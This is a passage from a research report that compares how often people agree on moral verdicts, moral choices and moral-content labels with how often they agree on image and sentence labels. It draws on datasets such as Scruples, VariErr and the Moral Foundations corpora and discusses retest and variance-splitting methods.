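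An average entropy of 0.74 nats over five labels means that average pairwise agreement is between 48 and 67 percent, whatever the pattern of votes. If verdict shares vary as BEST assumes, agreement is about 57 percent. Some of the disagreement is over fine distinctions, such as whether the writer alone was wrong or everybody was. Merging "everybody" with "the writer" and "nobody" with "the other party" raises the estimate to about 66 percent.

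### Newer forum data

Forum votes are not independent, because readers can see earlier comments before they vote. In an experiment reported in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026), 2,159 people each judged two dilemmas from the same forum, then judged them again. Some learned in between how many forum users agreed and disagreed with them. In that group, 15.9 percent of second answers had a different verdict or less confidence, compared with 5.3 percent in a control group that learned nothing about the votes. People were more likely to waver when more forum users disagreed with them. Visible votes therefore probably make the forum look more united than it would if everyone voted blind, but the experiment does not show by how much.

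The 135 dilemmas in this experiment received 54,827 votes in total and at least 50 each, which avoids the problem of small panels. But the researchers deliberately included extra contested stories, so an average over the set would be a poor guide to the forum as a whole. How certain each side sounded, as judged by a language model from the comments, is more informative. When the minority was less than about 30 percent of voters, the majority usually sounded more certain. When the vote was nearly even, either side could sound more certain. A close vote therefore does not always mean that everyone found the story hard to judge.

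Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected stories from the second half of 2024. They kept only votes that the writer was or wasn't in the wrong, because these made up 98.6 percent of the comments. In Scruples, which dates from 2018 and 2019, the corresponding two verdicts account for 84 percent of the votes. If forum users now choose between only two verdicts in practice, they will agree more often than before even if their opinions are the same.

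Their final set has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 votes, about 32 per dilemma. To keep language models from relying on memorized posts, the researchers had one model rewrite every story and then dropped any it still recognized as a forum post, which left only 7.2 percent of the stories. The reported shares for these are 63 percent against the writer and 27 percent in the writer's favour, roughly the reverse of Scruples. Either the filter greatly changed the mix of stories or the paper has swapped the two labels. Either way, it would be unwise to treat the set as typical of the forum.

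### Two questions about the same hundred dilemmas

Comparing forum stories with photographs or captions changes the items, people, labels and instructions at once. A better design is to ask the same people a moral question and a non-moral question about the same items. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) did this in *Moral Safety in LLMs* while preparing a test of whether language models treat people less fairly when their race or gender has to be inferred.

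Three annotators labelled 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher has seen a close friend and colleague bullying students, and can stay silent or report it. The annotators said what should be done, first from the dilemma alone and again after reading a bad consequence of each option. They also said which option was better for the person described, leaving morality aside, and whether the wording described that person in good, bad or neutral terms. In this example the person is the friend, who is better off if the teacher stays silent.

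| Question | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Dilemmas with all three agreeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which option is better for the person described? | 94–98% | 0.92 | 94 |
| Is the person described as good, bad or neutral? | 83–89% | 0.71 | |
| What should be done? (before reading consequences) | 65–68% | 0.32 | 49 |
| What should be done? (after reading consequences) | 66–69% | 0.36 | 52 |

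The ranges cover the three possible pairs of annotators, and the last column is calculated from them. If three annotators chose their labels by coin toss, they would all agree on about 25 dilemmas.

Agreement was almost 30 percentage points lower on what should be done than on what was best for the person. The same panel answered both questions about the same text, with the same number of possible answers, so the usual explanations for such a gap, such as harder text or different annotators, do not apply. Agreement expected by chance was about 50 percent for both questions, so kappa does not exaggerate the difference. Carelessness does not explain the gap either, because careless annotators would have disagreed about both questions.

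The number of unanimous dilemmas rose only from 49 to 52 when annotators read the consequences, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the annotators had disagreed mainly because they imagined different outcomes, telling them the outcomes should have increased agreement more. But the researchers described only one bad consequence of each option, so annotators still had to imagine many of the other outcomes.

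The main weakness is that a panel of three people can't represent a population. Adding dilemmas would only measure the same three people more precisely, and another three might share a moral outlook and agree far more often. With three annotators, every disagreement is also two against one, so a dilemma that splits the public in half looks the same as one on which a single annotator held an unusual view.

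Selection still affects the comparison when the questions are about the same items. These stories were written as dilemmas, so it should be hard to say what to do, but they were not chosen for being unclear about who benefits. The gap in disagreement would presumably be smaller for acts that hardly anyone defends. The question about who benefits is also unusually easy. The question about wording, which has no moral content either, produced more disagreement than the one about benefit, though still much less than the moral question.

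*That is Unacceptable* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a dataset about "cancelling", the public shaming or shunning of people for something they said or did. Annotators' average alpha was 0.50 for stance and 0.22 for acceptability. Alphas for different questions are hard to compare, so this is weaker evidence than the raw figures for the hundred dilemmas.

### Which of two acts is worse

Lourie and colleagues also built a collection of 10,000 pairs of acts. They extracted short descriptions of the acts from the titles of the forum stories, paired them at random, and asked Mechanical Turk workers which act in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five workers judged telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

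BEST gives an average entropy of 0.498 nats for the test pairs, out of a maximum of 0.693, which implies pairwise agreement between 64 and 68 percent. Under the method's usual assumption, pairwise agreement is about 67 percent and the majority share is about 75 percent. That level of pairwise agreement is very close to the 66 to 68 percent agreement on what should be done in the hundred dilemmas and the 66 percent agreement on forum verdicts reduced to two sides.

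The match is partly a coincidence, since the tasks differ in ways that raise or lower agreement. Lourie and colleagues vetted their workers with a program that rates people by how often they agree with others, which probably raised agreement. But workers could not answer that two acts were equally bad, so they may have guessed when neither act seemed wrong, which would lower agreement.

To look for patterns in the disagreement, Lourie and colleagues had 1,000 more people answer the same 20 pairs. They were testing an idea from moral foundations theory, which holds that people weigh a few basic concerns, such as care and fairness, differently. If so, a few underlying traits should predict people's answers, but a simple statistical model based on such traits left much of the variation unexplained. At least on these mild everyday acts, people do not divide neatly into a few moral groups, although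 researchers might find some structure with a more flexible model.

### Which value a text expresses

Moral foundations theory also supplies the categories for most moral-content labels. In *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020), at least three trained students labelled each of 35,108 tweets for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, with separate labels for upholding and violating each value. The researchers told the students to be consistent, but not to use shortcuts that would raise agreement at the expense of their own judgement.

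Hoover and colleagues describe the resulting kappas as relatively low, and agreement as reasonably high once they adjust for how rare the labels are. Both descriptions are accurate. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026), a later analysis of the same tweets, reports that annotators marked purity about 9 percent of the time and care about 20 percent. At those rates, the agreement expected by chance is 83 percent for purity and 68 percent for care. Raw agreement can therefore be high even if annotators seldom pick out the same tweets. The adjusted kappa has the same problem, because for a yes-or-no label it is twice the raw agreement minus one.

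*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides an example from outside moral psychology, in which three people relabeled texts from earlier studies. In four studies where fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive, raw agreement exceeded 85 percent while alpha stayed below 0.45. A single agreement figure is therefore close to useless for rare moral-content labels. Ren and colleagues found low to moderate alphas for all five foundations, with authority, loyalty and purity clearly below care and fairness.

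In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) instead checked how well each annotator's labels matched the majority's, using the Twitter data and two other collections.

| Texts | Annotators | Average F1 against the majority | Range across annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets, moral foundations | 23 | 0.65 | 0.49–0.75 |
| Reddit comments, moral foundations | 5 | 0.75 | 0.62–0.83 |
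| Arguments, human values | 38 | 0.80 | 0.63–0.99 |

F1 is 1 when an annotator always matches the majority. These scores are somewhat flattering, because most texts had three or four annotators and each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. (Hoover and colleagues list 13 annotators for the tweets, while both later studies count 23.)

Procedural differences probably explain much of the variation between the rows. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) trained 27 students for two months and then kept five, partly because those five agreed well with the others. They also added a label for texts that sound moral but don't fit any foundation, so annotators no longer had to force a vague comment into a category. The dataset of arguments had stricter guidelines. Each of these choices would raise agreement even if people's values were no more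 alike.

Falk and Lapesa also tested whether features of the text predict disagreement. Length, emotional tone, irony and similar features explained 18 percent of the variation for tweets, 10 percent for Reddit comments and 3 percent for arguments. Annotators generally disagreed more about more complex texts. Falk and Lapesa did not test the effect of annotators' own politics or values, although the Twitter and Reddit projects had both gathered that information.

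Ren and colleagues trained a language model to predict individual labels, with and without the annotator's identity as an input. Including the identity raised the model's average F1 from 0.63 to 0.73, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from annotators' consistent habits. One student might apply "purity" to any mention of disgust, while another reserves it for religion. Such a habit could reflect the student's values, but it could equally reflect how they read the category's definition.

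Moral content is hard to label in pictures as well as in text. In *MoralCLIP* (2025), people labelled 200 images for moral foundations, and alpha ranged from 0.18 for fairness to 0.42 for care. People agree much more when they label images with categories such as "deer", as in CIFAR-10H, where the estimates correspond to a kappa of about 0.9.

But low agreement of this kind is weak evidence of moral disagreement. Falk and Lapesa quote a tweet demanding respect, integrity, humility and compassion from a president. Two annotators labelled it "care" and one labelled it "fairness", but all three may have had the same opinion of the president and of compassion.

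### How selection moves the figures

The way researchers choose items can change the amount of disagreement as much as the topic does. Suppose that the share of people who pick the first of two answers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. This is a made-up population, but its average entropy is 0.50 nats, almost exactly that of the paired acts. A panel of five would split five to nothing on a third of the items, four to one on another third, and three to two on the rest. If new annotators then labelled each group, they would agree at these rates:

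| Items kept | Pairwise agreement among new annotators |
| --- | --- |
| All | 67% |
| Panel was unanimous | 79% |
| Panel split four to one | 64% |
| Panel split three to two | 57% |

Among the same people answering the same kind of question, measured agreement depends on which items a team keeps. A team that kept only the unanimous items would record 100 percent agreement, and even a careful replication would find 79 percent. The figure would be 57 percent if the team kept only the closest splits.

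Hendrycks and colleagues released the ETHICS dataset in 2020 to test whether language models know widely shared moral judgements. They kept items on which annotators agreed, which makes sense for a test because it needs an answer key. The dataset shows that researchers can find plenty of moral questions with a clear consensus answer. But because the team selected items for agreement, we can't use the level of agreement in the dataset to estimate how often people agree about right and wrong.

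Published dilemmas select in the opposite direction, and so do advice forums, because they attract people in doubt. There is no obvious neutral sample between these extremes. A photograph collection can at least draw on pictures people happened to take, but nobody has a list of everyday acts to sample from, and most everyday acts, such as making tea or catching a bus, would raise no moral question.

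### Images, sentences and moral questions side by side

The table combines the moral figures with the image and language baselines. Figures marked "about" are estimates, as are the ranges for CIFAR-10N and the sentence pairs. The ranges for contested sentence pairs are calculated from the entropies Nie and colleagues published, in the same way as for the forum stories. Cells are empty where no suitable figure is available.

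| Task | How the items were chosen | Labels per item | Pairwise agreement | Expected by chance | Majority share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Images** | | | | | |
| CIFAR-10H, ten classes | Whole test set of blurred pictures | about 51 | about 92% | 10% | about 95% |
| CIFAR-10N, ten classes | Whole training set, less careful workers | 3 | 60–74% | 10% | |
| ImageNet, expert check of two labels | Nearly half flagged as suspicious | 2 or more | 77% | about 54% | |
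| **Sentence pairs** | | | | | |
| SNLI and MNLI | Whole development sets | 5 | 75–80% | about 33% | |
| SNLI, contested | Three of five had agreed | 100 | 60–72% | | |
| MNLI, contested | Three of five had agreed | 100 | 48–59% | | |
| **Moral verdicts** | | | | | |
| Scruples stories, five verdicts | Posted by people in doubt | median 8 | about 57% | about 40% | |
| Scruples stories, reduced to two sides | Posted by people in doubt | median 8 | about 66% | about 52% | |
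| Russo and colleagues' stories | Not recognizable as forum posts | about 32 | | | |
| Chen, Shin and colleagues' dilemmas | Contested stories oversampled | 50 or more | | | |
| **Moral choices** | | | | | |
| Scruples, worse of two acts | Random pairs of acts from the stories | 5 or 10 | about 67% | 50% | about 75% |
| 100 dilemmas, what should be done | Written as dilemmas | 3 | 66–68% | about 50% | |
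| 100 dilemmas, what is best for the person | Written as dilemmas | 3 | 96% | about 50% | |
| **Moral content** | | | | | |
| Twitter corpus, per foundation | Moral language oversampled | 3 to 8 | | 68–83% | |

People agree less about these moral questions than about ordinary sentence pairs, even though guessing alone would produce more agreement on most of the moral questions. Comparing them with contested sentence pairs may be fairer, since the moral items also come mostly from doubtful cases. Agreement on contested pairs ranges from 48 to 72 percent, and every estimate for moral verdicts and choices is within that range. The overlap does not prove that moral and linguistic disagreement are equally common, because nobody has matched the two kinds of item for how strongly they were selected for doubtful cases. But because of the overlap, agreement of 57 or 67 percent on a moral question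 is not by itself a sign of anything peculiar to morality.

The drop in agreement on the hundred dilemmas is harder to explain away, because the same three people answered both questions. Their agreement fell from 96 percent on what would benefit someone to about 67 percent on what ought to be done.

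## Separating mistakes, ambiguity and settled differences of view

Agreement on what ought to be done in the hundred dilemmas was about 67 percent. The annotators may have disagreed because they misread some stories, filled the gaps in them differently, or held different moral principles. The same label counts can result from any of the reasons Plank gives for why labels vary, including unclear items, unsure annotators, genuine disagreement and questions with more than one correct answer.

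Suppose that 100 people split 60 to 40 on each of three items. The first is a photograph so blurred that everyone guesses, choosing "deer" six times in ten. The second is a story in which 40 readers overlooked the word "not". The third is a story about a broken promise, and 60 readers care more than the other 40 about keeping promises. Pairwise agreement is about 52 percent on each item. But if researchers asked everyone again, people would guess afresh at the photograph, the 40 readers who missed "not" would change their answers once they noticed it, and nobody would change their answer about the promise.

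Five tests help tell such cases apart. Each cell of the table gives the result that would point to the cause at the top of its column.

| Test | Mistake | Ambiguity | Settled difference of view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the same people again | Slips disappear | Answers waver | Answers stay the same |
| Have annotators review reasons | They reject their own | They accept their own and opposing ones | They accept their own and reject opposing ones |
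| Split the variance | Much of it lies between occasions | Much of it lies between items | Much of it lies in how particular people judge particular items |
| Compare groups | Differences follow skill or care | Differences follow dialect or background | Differences follow values |
| Train people or let them talk | A fact ends the dispute | A rule about a word ends it | The dispute survives both |

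No single test conclusively separates mistakes, ambiguity and settled differences of view, partly because these causes of disagreement overlap. For example, someone who always counts weaving as sewing, and stands by it, has a settled view about an ambiguous word.

### Asking the same people again

A retest compares how often people contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other. If S is the chance that a person gives an item the same label twice, and A is the pairwise agreement between different people, then

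stable share of disagreement = 1 − (1 − S) / (1 − A)

If people contradict themselves on 10 percent of items and each other on 40 percent, three quarters of the disagreement is stable. The stable share is zero for the blurred photograph and 100 percent for the promise. The formula assumes that people answer afresh the second time, so anyone who remembers their first answer will look more settled than they are.

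In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had 30 students judge 540 pairings of a thing with a category, in two sessions about a month apart. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and gave the same answers the second time. On cases such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers. Ambiguity is the natural explanation when people disagree about the same items on which they waver individually, because they have no firm answer for things near the edge of a category. But wavering doesn't explain all the disagreement, since the students matched their own earlier answers considerably more often than they matched each other's.

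A larger experiment found stable differences in how people understand some ordinary words. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half of them judged animals and half judged American politicians, and everyone answered each question twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88 percent of cases, while two different people agreed in 50 percent.

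Those two figures are probably not on the same scale. When a question has two possible answers, pairwise agreement in a large group can't fall noticeably below 50 percent, the level an even split produces. Marti and colleagues report averages as low as 33 percent for individual words, so their 50 percent must be some other measure, and ordinary pairwise agreement was presumably higher. If it was between 50 and 75 percent, between half and three quarters of the disagreement was stable.

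Their other results also point to stable differences. A statistical model that allowed for people's inconsistency sorted the participants into 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about the same animals and politicians, and when a question was repeated they gave the same answer 86 percent of the time. Most agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The repeats came within a single session, so memory may have raised the match rates. Even so, people can evidently hold to different answers about finches and seals, so persistence alone does not make a moral disagreement special.

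People were also mostly unaware of these differences. They expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many actually did. Two people who use a word differently may therefore think they disagree about what it refers to.

Researchers have run similar retests on moral choices, often about who should get a donated kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), 30 people in one study and 82 in another chose between pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a larger study, in which 404 people completed at least three of five sessions. The patients differed in eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session.

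The double repetition separates two kinds of instability. A person who switches back and forth within one session is probably undecided or careless. A person who picks one patient throughout the early sessions and the other throughout the later ones has more likely changed their mind. Both papers treat unstable answers as a problem for building people's moral preferences into a computer system. But a choice between two patients with opposite advantages is closer to the bookends than to the chair, so instability there would not show that moral judgements are unstable in general.

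The experiment on forum dilemmas by Chen, Shin and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much disagreement over moral verdicts is stable. In its control group, at most 5.3 percent of second answers gave a different verdict from the first. If different people agreed 57 to 67 percent of the time, as they do on the moral verdicts and choices measured earlier, more than 80 percent of their disagreement was stable. This estimate is probably too high, because people had already judged the same dilemmas in the experiment and may have wanted to seem consistent.

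Inconsistency can be much more common than that. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. If different people agreed 75 percent of the time on a task, that much self-contradiction would leave no stable disagreement between them. Because the intervals and tasks differ so much, these figures can't show whether moral labels are more stable than other labels. CIFAR-10H can't show this either, because it has only one answer per person for each picture.

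A retest can also change the wording. Psychologists have often found that people's answers to a moral problem depend on how it is described, but they usually gave each description to a different group. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, object that this can't show how many individuals are affected. If 60 percent approve of an act under one description and 40 percent under another, anywhere from 20 to 100 percent of people could be changing their answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore gave the same people both versions, for four types of framing effect. A verdict that depends on the wording is unlikely to be a settled view, even if the person repeats it whenever the wording is the same.

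People may also repeat an answer they have not considered carefully. Someone who thinks that kayaks are canoes will label the same picture of a kayak "canoe" again next month. A retest reveals slips, but not mistakes caused by a lasting false belief.

### Letting annotators review reasons

If annotators write down why they chose a label, they can later judge whether the reason holds up. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used this idea to build the VariErr dataset in 2024. Four annotators labelled 500 of ChaosNLI's contested MNLI pairs and explained each label. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written which. A label counts as a mistake if the annotator rejects their own explanation for it, and as a reasonable answer if they still accept the explanation, even if few people chose that label.

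Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed these judgements in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. The published odds imply that a typical annotator rejected about 7 percent of their own labels. The likely range across the four annotators was roughly 2 to 21 percent, which puts the average at about 10 percent.

By comparison, about one label in five differed from the consensus. Even if all the labels that annotators rejected on a second look were among these, annotators still stood by about half of the labels that differed. Treating minority labels as mistakes would therefore have been wrong at least about half the time.

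Annotators also accepted many reasons for labels they had not chosen. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that Cohen's kappa between pairs of the four annotators was only 0.31 to 0.41, meaning they chose different labels roughly 40 percent of the time. By a rough calculation from the published model, they still accepted about 84 percent of all explanations, so they must have accepted around half or more of those for labels that differed from their own. This suggests ambiguity, because annotators who thought only one label was right would have rejected more of the explanations for other labels. It is not conclusive, because a person can find an explanation coherent without being persuaded by it.

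Chew and colleagues also found that labels departed from the consensus about 35 percent of the time on ambiguous items, compared with 6 percent on other items. But annotators rejected slightly fewer of their own labels on the ambiguous items, about 6 percent compared with 8 percent on the others. This should happen if several answers are reasonable and each person knows why they gave theirs. Part of the pattern may come from the method, though, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to decide which items were ambiguous.

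The nearest equivalent for pictures is the second review of ImageNet labels by Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, although the reviewers often judged labels that were not their own. For moral verdicts, Scruples has votes but no second round in which voters judge reasons.

Such a test would be simple to run. Some weeks after blaming the salesperson at the closed door, a reader would review their own reason and another reader's reason for blaming the writer. If they accepted both, that would suggest the story can be read in two ways. If they accepted only their own, and there was no dispute about what had happened at the door, they would have a settled view.

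### Splitting the variance

Variance splitting estimates how much of the variation in labels comes from items, from people and from occasions. Chew and colleagues adapt a model from psychology and survey research, where it serves to separate a person's real attitude from errors in measuring it. Their version treats annotator *i*'s label for item *j* on occasion *t* as the product of five things:

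label = f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

- μⱼ is the reading of the item that people share.
- δᵢⱼ is the annotator's own stable departure from that reading. One person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, and another never does.
- βⱼ is the difficulty of the item for everyone. Without context, nobody can give a steady answer about "Oh, that's just perfect".
- ρᵢ is a general tendency of the annotator. Someone may think sarcasm offensive but regularly fail to notice it.
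- σᵢⱼₜ is whatever differs on the day, such as tiredness or distraction.

In this report's terms, δ is a settled difference of view, β is ambiguity, and σ is a source of mistakes. The annotator's general tendency, ρ, is harder to classify because it could be a lack of skill or a strict standard.

If a task has a single shared truth, δ is zero for everyone. If each annotator has their own truth, people can disagree without anyone making an error. Chew and colleagues propose a test of which description fits better, using VariErr's second round to estimate what affects the chance that a judge will accept a given label. With one shared truth, most of the variance should come from the items, because some are hard for everybody. With individual truths, more should come from who wrote the label and from particular pairings of writer and judge, because like-minded people would accept each other's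 labels.

| Source of variation in acceptance | Variance | Share of the four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge | 1.16 | 49% |
| The item | 0.94 | 40% |
| The pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
| The writer | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than one shared truth, but the result is mixed by the criteria in their own formulas. The item accounts for four times as much variance as the pairing and nearly fifty times as much as the writer, which is the opposite of what individual truths should produce. One shared truth does not fit either, because the judge accounts for the largest share. Chew and colleagues count the judge's share as evidence of stable individual stances, but some judges may just be stricter than others about what makes an acceptable explanation. People can differ in strictness while reading every sentence the same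 way.

The 16 pairings of four writers with four judges are also less informative than they look, because in four of them the judge and the writer are the same person. If people tend to accept their own reasons, that alone will produce variation between pairings in the model, even if no two annotators think alike. With only four judges, any estimate of how much judges vary is also very uncertain.

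A more basic limitation is that the statistical test has no term for a particular judge's reaction to a particular item, which the general model represents as δ. A person might be strict about promises and lenient about rudeness but average overall. *Who and What?* (2026), which compared the effects of texts and of annotator characteristics, suggests that such combinations of person and item explain much of the variation in labels. To measure them, a variance study has to include a retest, because researchers can't distinguish a lasting reaction from a slip unless each person judges the same item more than once.

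Another difficulty appears in *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (Kellert, Kondury and colleagues, 2026), in which four students scored 6,323 survey answers about COVID-19 from Ecuador and Peru for how well they matched official health guidance. Differences between survey questions accounted for 33.7 percent of the variance in the 17,305 scores and differences between annotators for 1.1 percent, leaving 65.1 percent unexplained. Kellert and colleagues conclude that disagreement comes mainly from the difficulty of the concepts and very little from the annotators.

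But the percentages divide up the variance of the scores, not of the disagreement. Even if the four students had agreed on the score for every answer, scores would still have differed between questions, because the public knows more about some subjects than others. On how COVID-19 spreads, for instance, the average scores of the least and most educated groups differed by 0.515 on a scale from 0 to 1. The unexplained 65.1 percent likewise includes both real differences between good and bad answers and differences between annotators scoring the same answer.

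The 1.1 percent does show that no student was much more generous than the others overall. This is unsurprising because all four had trained on the same scoring scheme and used the same official answers. People judging whether the writer of a forum story was in the wrong would have no official answers, and could differ much more in how harshly they judge.

### Differences that follow groups or values

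If people disagree because they have different values, knowing someone's values should help predict their labels. Xu and Jurgens report that Davani and colleagues found this for offensive language in 2024, with people's moral values affecting their judgements of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background did. Xu and Jurgens also cite work by Biester and colleagues, in which demographic traits did not consistently explain why annotators differed on natural-language inference, word similarity and sentiment.

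The contrast fits the idea that values divide people over offensiveness but not over sentence meaning. However, one group of researchers measured moral values and the other measured demographic traits, which are a poor substitute for values. A fair comparison would give the same moral questionnaire to people who label sentence pairs and check whether it predicts their labels.

The "cancelling" dataset, CADE, comes closer to a matched test, because the same 57 people answered a descriptive question and a moral one about the same YouTube comments. For each comment on a celebrity in trouble, they said whether it attacked or defended the celebrity and rated how unacceptable it was from 1 to 4. They also answered 30 survey questions about their moral concerns. *That is Unacceptable* sorts them into a group of 41 and a group of 16, and the smaller group cares more about loyalty, authority and purity.

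On average, the two groups found the comments equally unacceptable (2.03 each). They differed only on particular celebrities. The smaller group was harsher about comments on the television host Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 against 2.05) and more lenient about those on the former kickboxer Andrew Tate (1.66 against 1.78). Moral outlook evidently did not make people strict or lenient in general, so an analysis of overall averages alone would have missed its effect.

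The descriptive labels differed too. The smaller group labelled comments on the author J.K. Rowling as containing an attack 21 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the larger group. If moral outlook affects how people read a comment as well as how they judge it, some disagreement about acceptability may begin as disagreement about what the commenter meant. None of these gaps is strong evidence on its own, because 16 people are a small group and each person saw only a tenth of the comments, so the two groups were partly rating different texts.

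Groups can also label differently for reasons unrelated to values. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics, who presumably knew the slang less well, and a study that found differences between men and women on a grammar task. Chew and colleagues write that annotators may agree because they learned from the same examples or share a bad habit, such as assuming that a statement follows from a text if it repeats the text's words. Researchers can explain the slang or point out the habit, and if the difference then disappears, it did not come from values.

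Conversely, a settled difference of view may not follow any group that researchers measured. Using a mixture test, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found clusters of ratings for some sentence pairs but did not identify who was in them, and Lourie and colleagues could not use a few moral traits to explain people's choices between mild everyday acts. People may have firm views on toddlers in libraries that their views on loyalty and fairness don't predict.

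### Training and discussion

Discussion works well for pictures. Northcutt and colleagues' experts settled all their disagreements over ImageNet labels by talking. Other disputes are settled by stipulating a definition, without any new evidence about the thing being classified. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes counted as vegetables for import tax, because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words over the botanical one.

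Training can raise agreement on moral-content labels in the same way. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) collected German texts that use moral words and labeled whether each one moralizes, meaning it uses a moral value to support a demand. A complaint that the mayor ignores child poverty while spending on prestige projects counts as moralizing, but a neutral report of research on child poverty does not. Two annotators with a background in linguistics, working separately with a checklist and examples, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71.

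That is higher than most kappas for moral labels, but the two annotators had often agreed on an answer that the experts later rejected. Three experts reviewed the test-set texts labeled neutral in the first round and reclassified 278 of them as moralizing, about a quarter by a rough count from the published totals.

A smaller comparison suggests why. Five members of the project labelled the same 150 texts using the same detailed instructions. The two student assistants, who had a few months' experience, found moralizing in 23 to 24 percent of the texts. The three experts, who had from one to more than two years' experience, found it in 38 percent on average and agreed with each other more than the students did. Becker and colleagues explain that the project's definition is broader than the everyday idea of moralizing, and that people take time to learn it. The published counts give a pairwise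 agreement of about 80 percent across all five, compared with about 56 percent expected by chance.

So with experience, people agreed more because they came closer to using a word the way the project did. No one had to change their mind about child poverty. The result is good evidence that a rule can reduce ambiguity about a moral category, but it leaves open whether anything would resolve a dispute over a moral verdict.

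Even for verdicts, rising agreement after a discussion can be misleading, because people may be giving way to the majority, as some seem to have done in Chen, Shin and colleagues' experiment. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people labelling ambiguous videos, cautions that higher agreement may mean either less random noise or the loss of real differences between annotators. The researchers therefore examined several measures together, including where people placed the boundaries of events, which labels they chose and how they edited existing annotations.

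For a moral discussion, the equivalent precaution would be to record why people changed their answers. Someone who says "I hadn't noticed that the visitor was invited" has corrected a mistake, while someone who says "if that's what you mean by rude, then yes" has accepted a definition. Asking everyone again in private a month later, with some new stories included, would show who had merely gone along with the others, because people who had noticed a fact or adopted a rule should apply it to the new stories too.

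### Running the tests on matched items

Most of these studies covered only one kind of label. The kidney studies repeated moral choices, Marti and colleagues repeated questions about animals and politicians, and VariErr's annotators reviewed reasons about sentence pairs. The studies differ in the time between sessions, the number of options and how contested the items were, so comparing their figures can't isolate the effect of a question being moral. In CADE and the hundred dilemmas, the same people answered both a moral and a descriptive question about the same texts. But CADE's annotators answered each question only once, and the dilemma annotators answered the moral question again only after reading new information about consequences.

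A matched test would use blurred photographs, sentence pairs and moral stories on which an earlier panel had split to the same degree. A new group, much larger than three or four people, would label all of them twice, about a month apart, with the same number of options each time. They would then review their own reasons and the best reasons for the opposite answer.

The design would make pairwise agreement about equal across the three sets, so any difference in the stable share would come from how often people contradicted themselves. A higher stable share for the stories would not be enough to set them apart, since people also label finches consistently. It would be more telling if people kept their verdicts on the stories and rejected the opposing reasons, but accepted the opposing reasons for the sentence pairs.

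## Whether moral disagreement differs in kind or in degree

Even if the matched test showed that people stand by their moral verdicts more firmly than by other labels, philosophers would still disagree about what this meant. Some would conclude that one side was persistently wrong about the moral question, and others that both sides were right by their own standards. Deciding whether moral disagreement differs in kind therefore requires philosophical argument as well as agreement figures.

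Two cases help in comparing the arguments. In the first, researchers decided to label a toy gun in ImageNet as a gun. *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Sodoma, 2021) describes the second, in which two people from communities with different customs disagree about whether eating animals is morally wrong, and talking does not resolve it.

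### The case for a difference of degree

Moral categories, like other categories, have clear cases and unclear borders. Hardly anyone defends robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, just as hardly anyone denies that a chair is furniture. People are less sure whether it is wrong to close a door on a salesperson, or whether bookends are furniture. A toy gun is a borderline case too, but nobody concludes from it that whether something is a gun is always a matter of opinion.

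Many moral disputes also rest on disputed facts. In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) distinguish arguments about means from arguments about ends. Evidence could in principle settle a question about means, such as whether low taxes are an efficient way to achieve a just and productive society. An example of a question about ends is whether it is defensible to end the life of a terminally ill person in pain. The dispute about meat involves both, because people who disagree about eating animals often also disagree about how much farm animals suffer and whether people can stay healthy without meat.

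*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence that a moral category can behave like a colour. Harvard students saw a long series of items, one at a time, and judged whether each belonged to a category. The mix of items stayed the same for some students, but for the others the researchers made members of the category rare partway through.

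| Question | Students | Items judged by each | Share from the category, start to end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this dot blue? | 21 | 1,000 dots, from very purple to very blue | 50% to 6% |
| Is this person a threat? | 48 | 800 computer-generated faces | 50% to 6% |
| Should researchers be allowed to run this study? | 84 | 240 short proposals | 33% to 4% |

When blue dots became rare, students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students whose mix of dots stayed the same judged them at the end almost exactly as they had at the start. In further experiments, the shift appeared even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. Making blue dots more common had the opposite effect.

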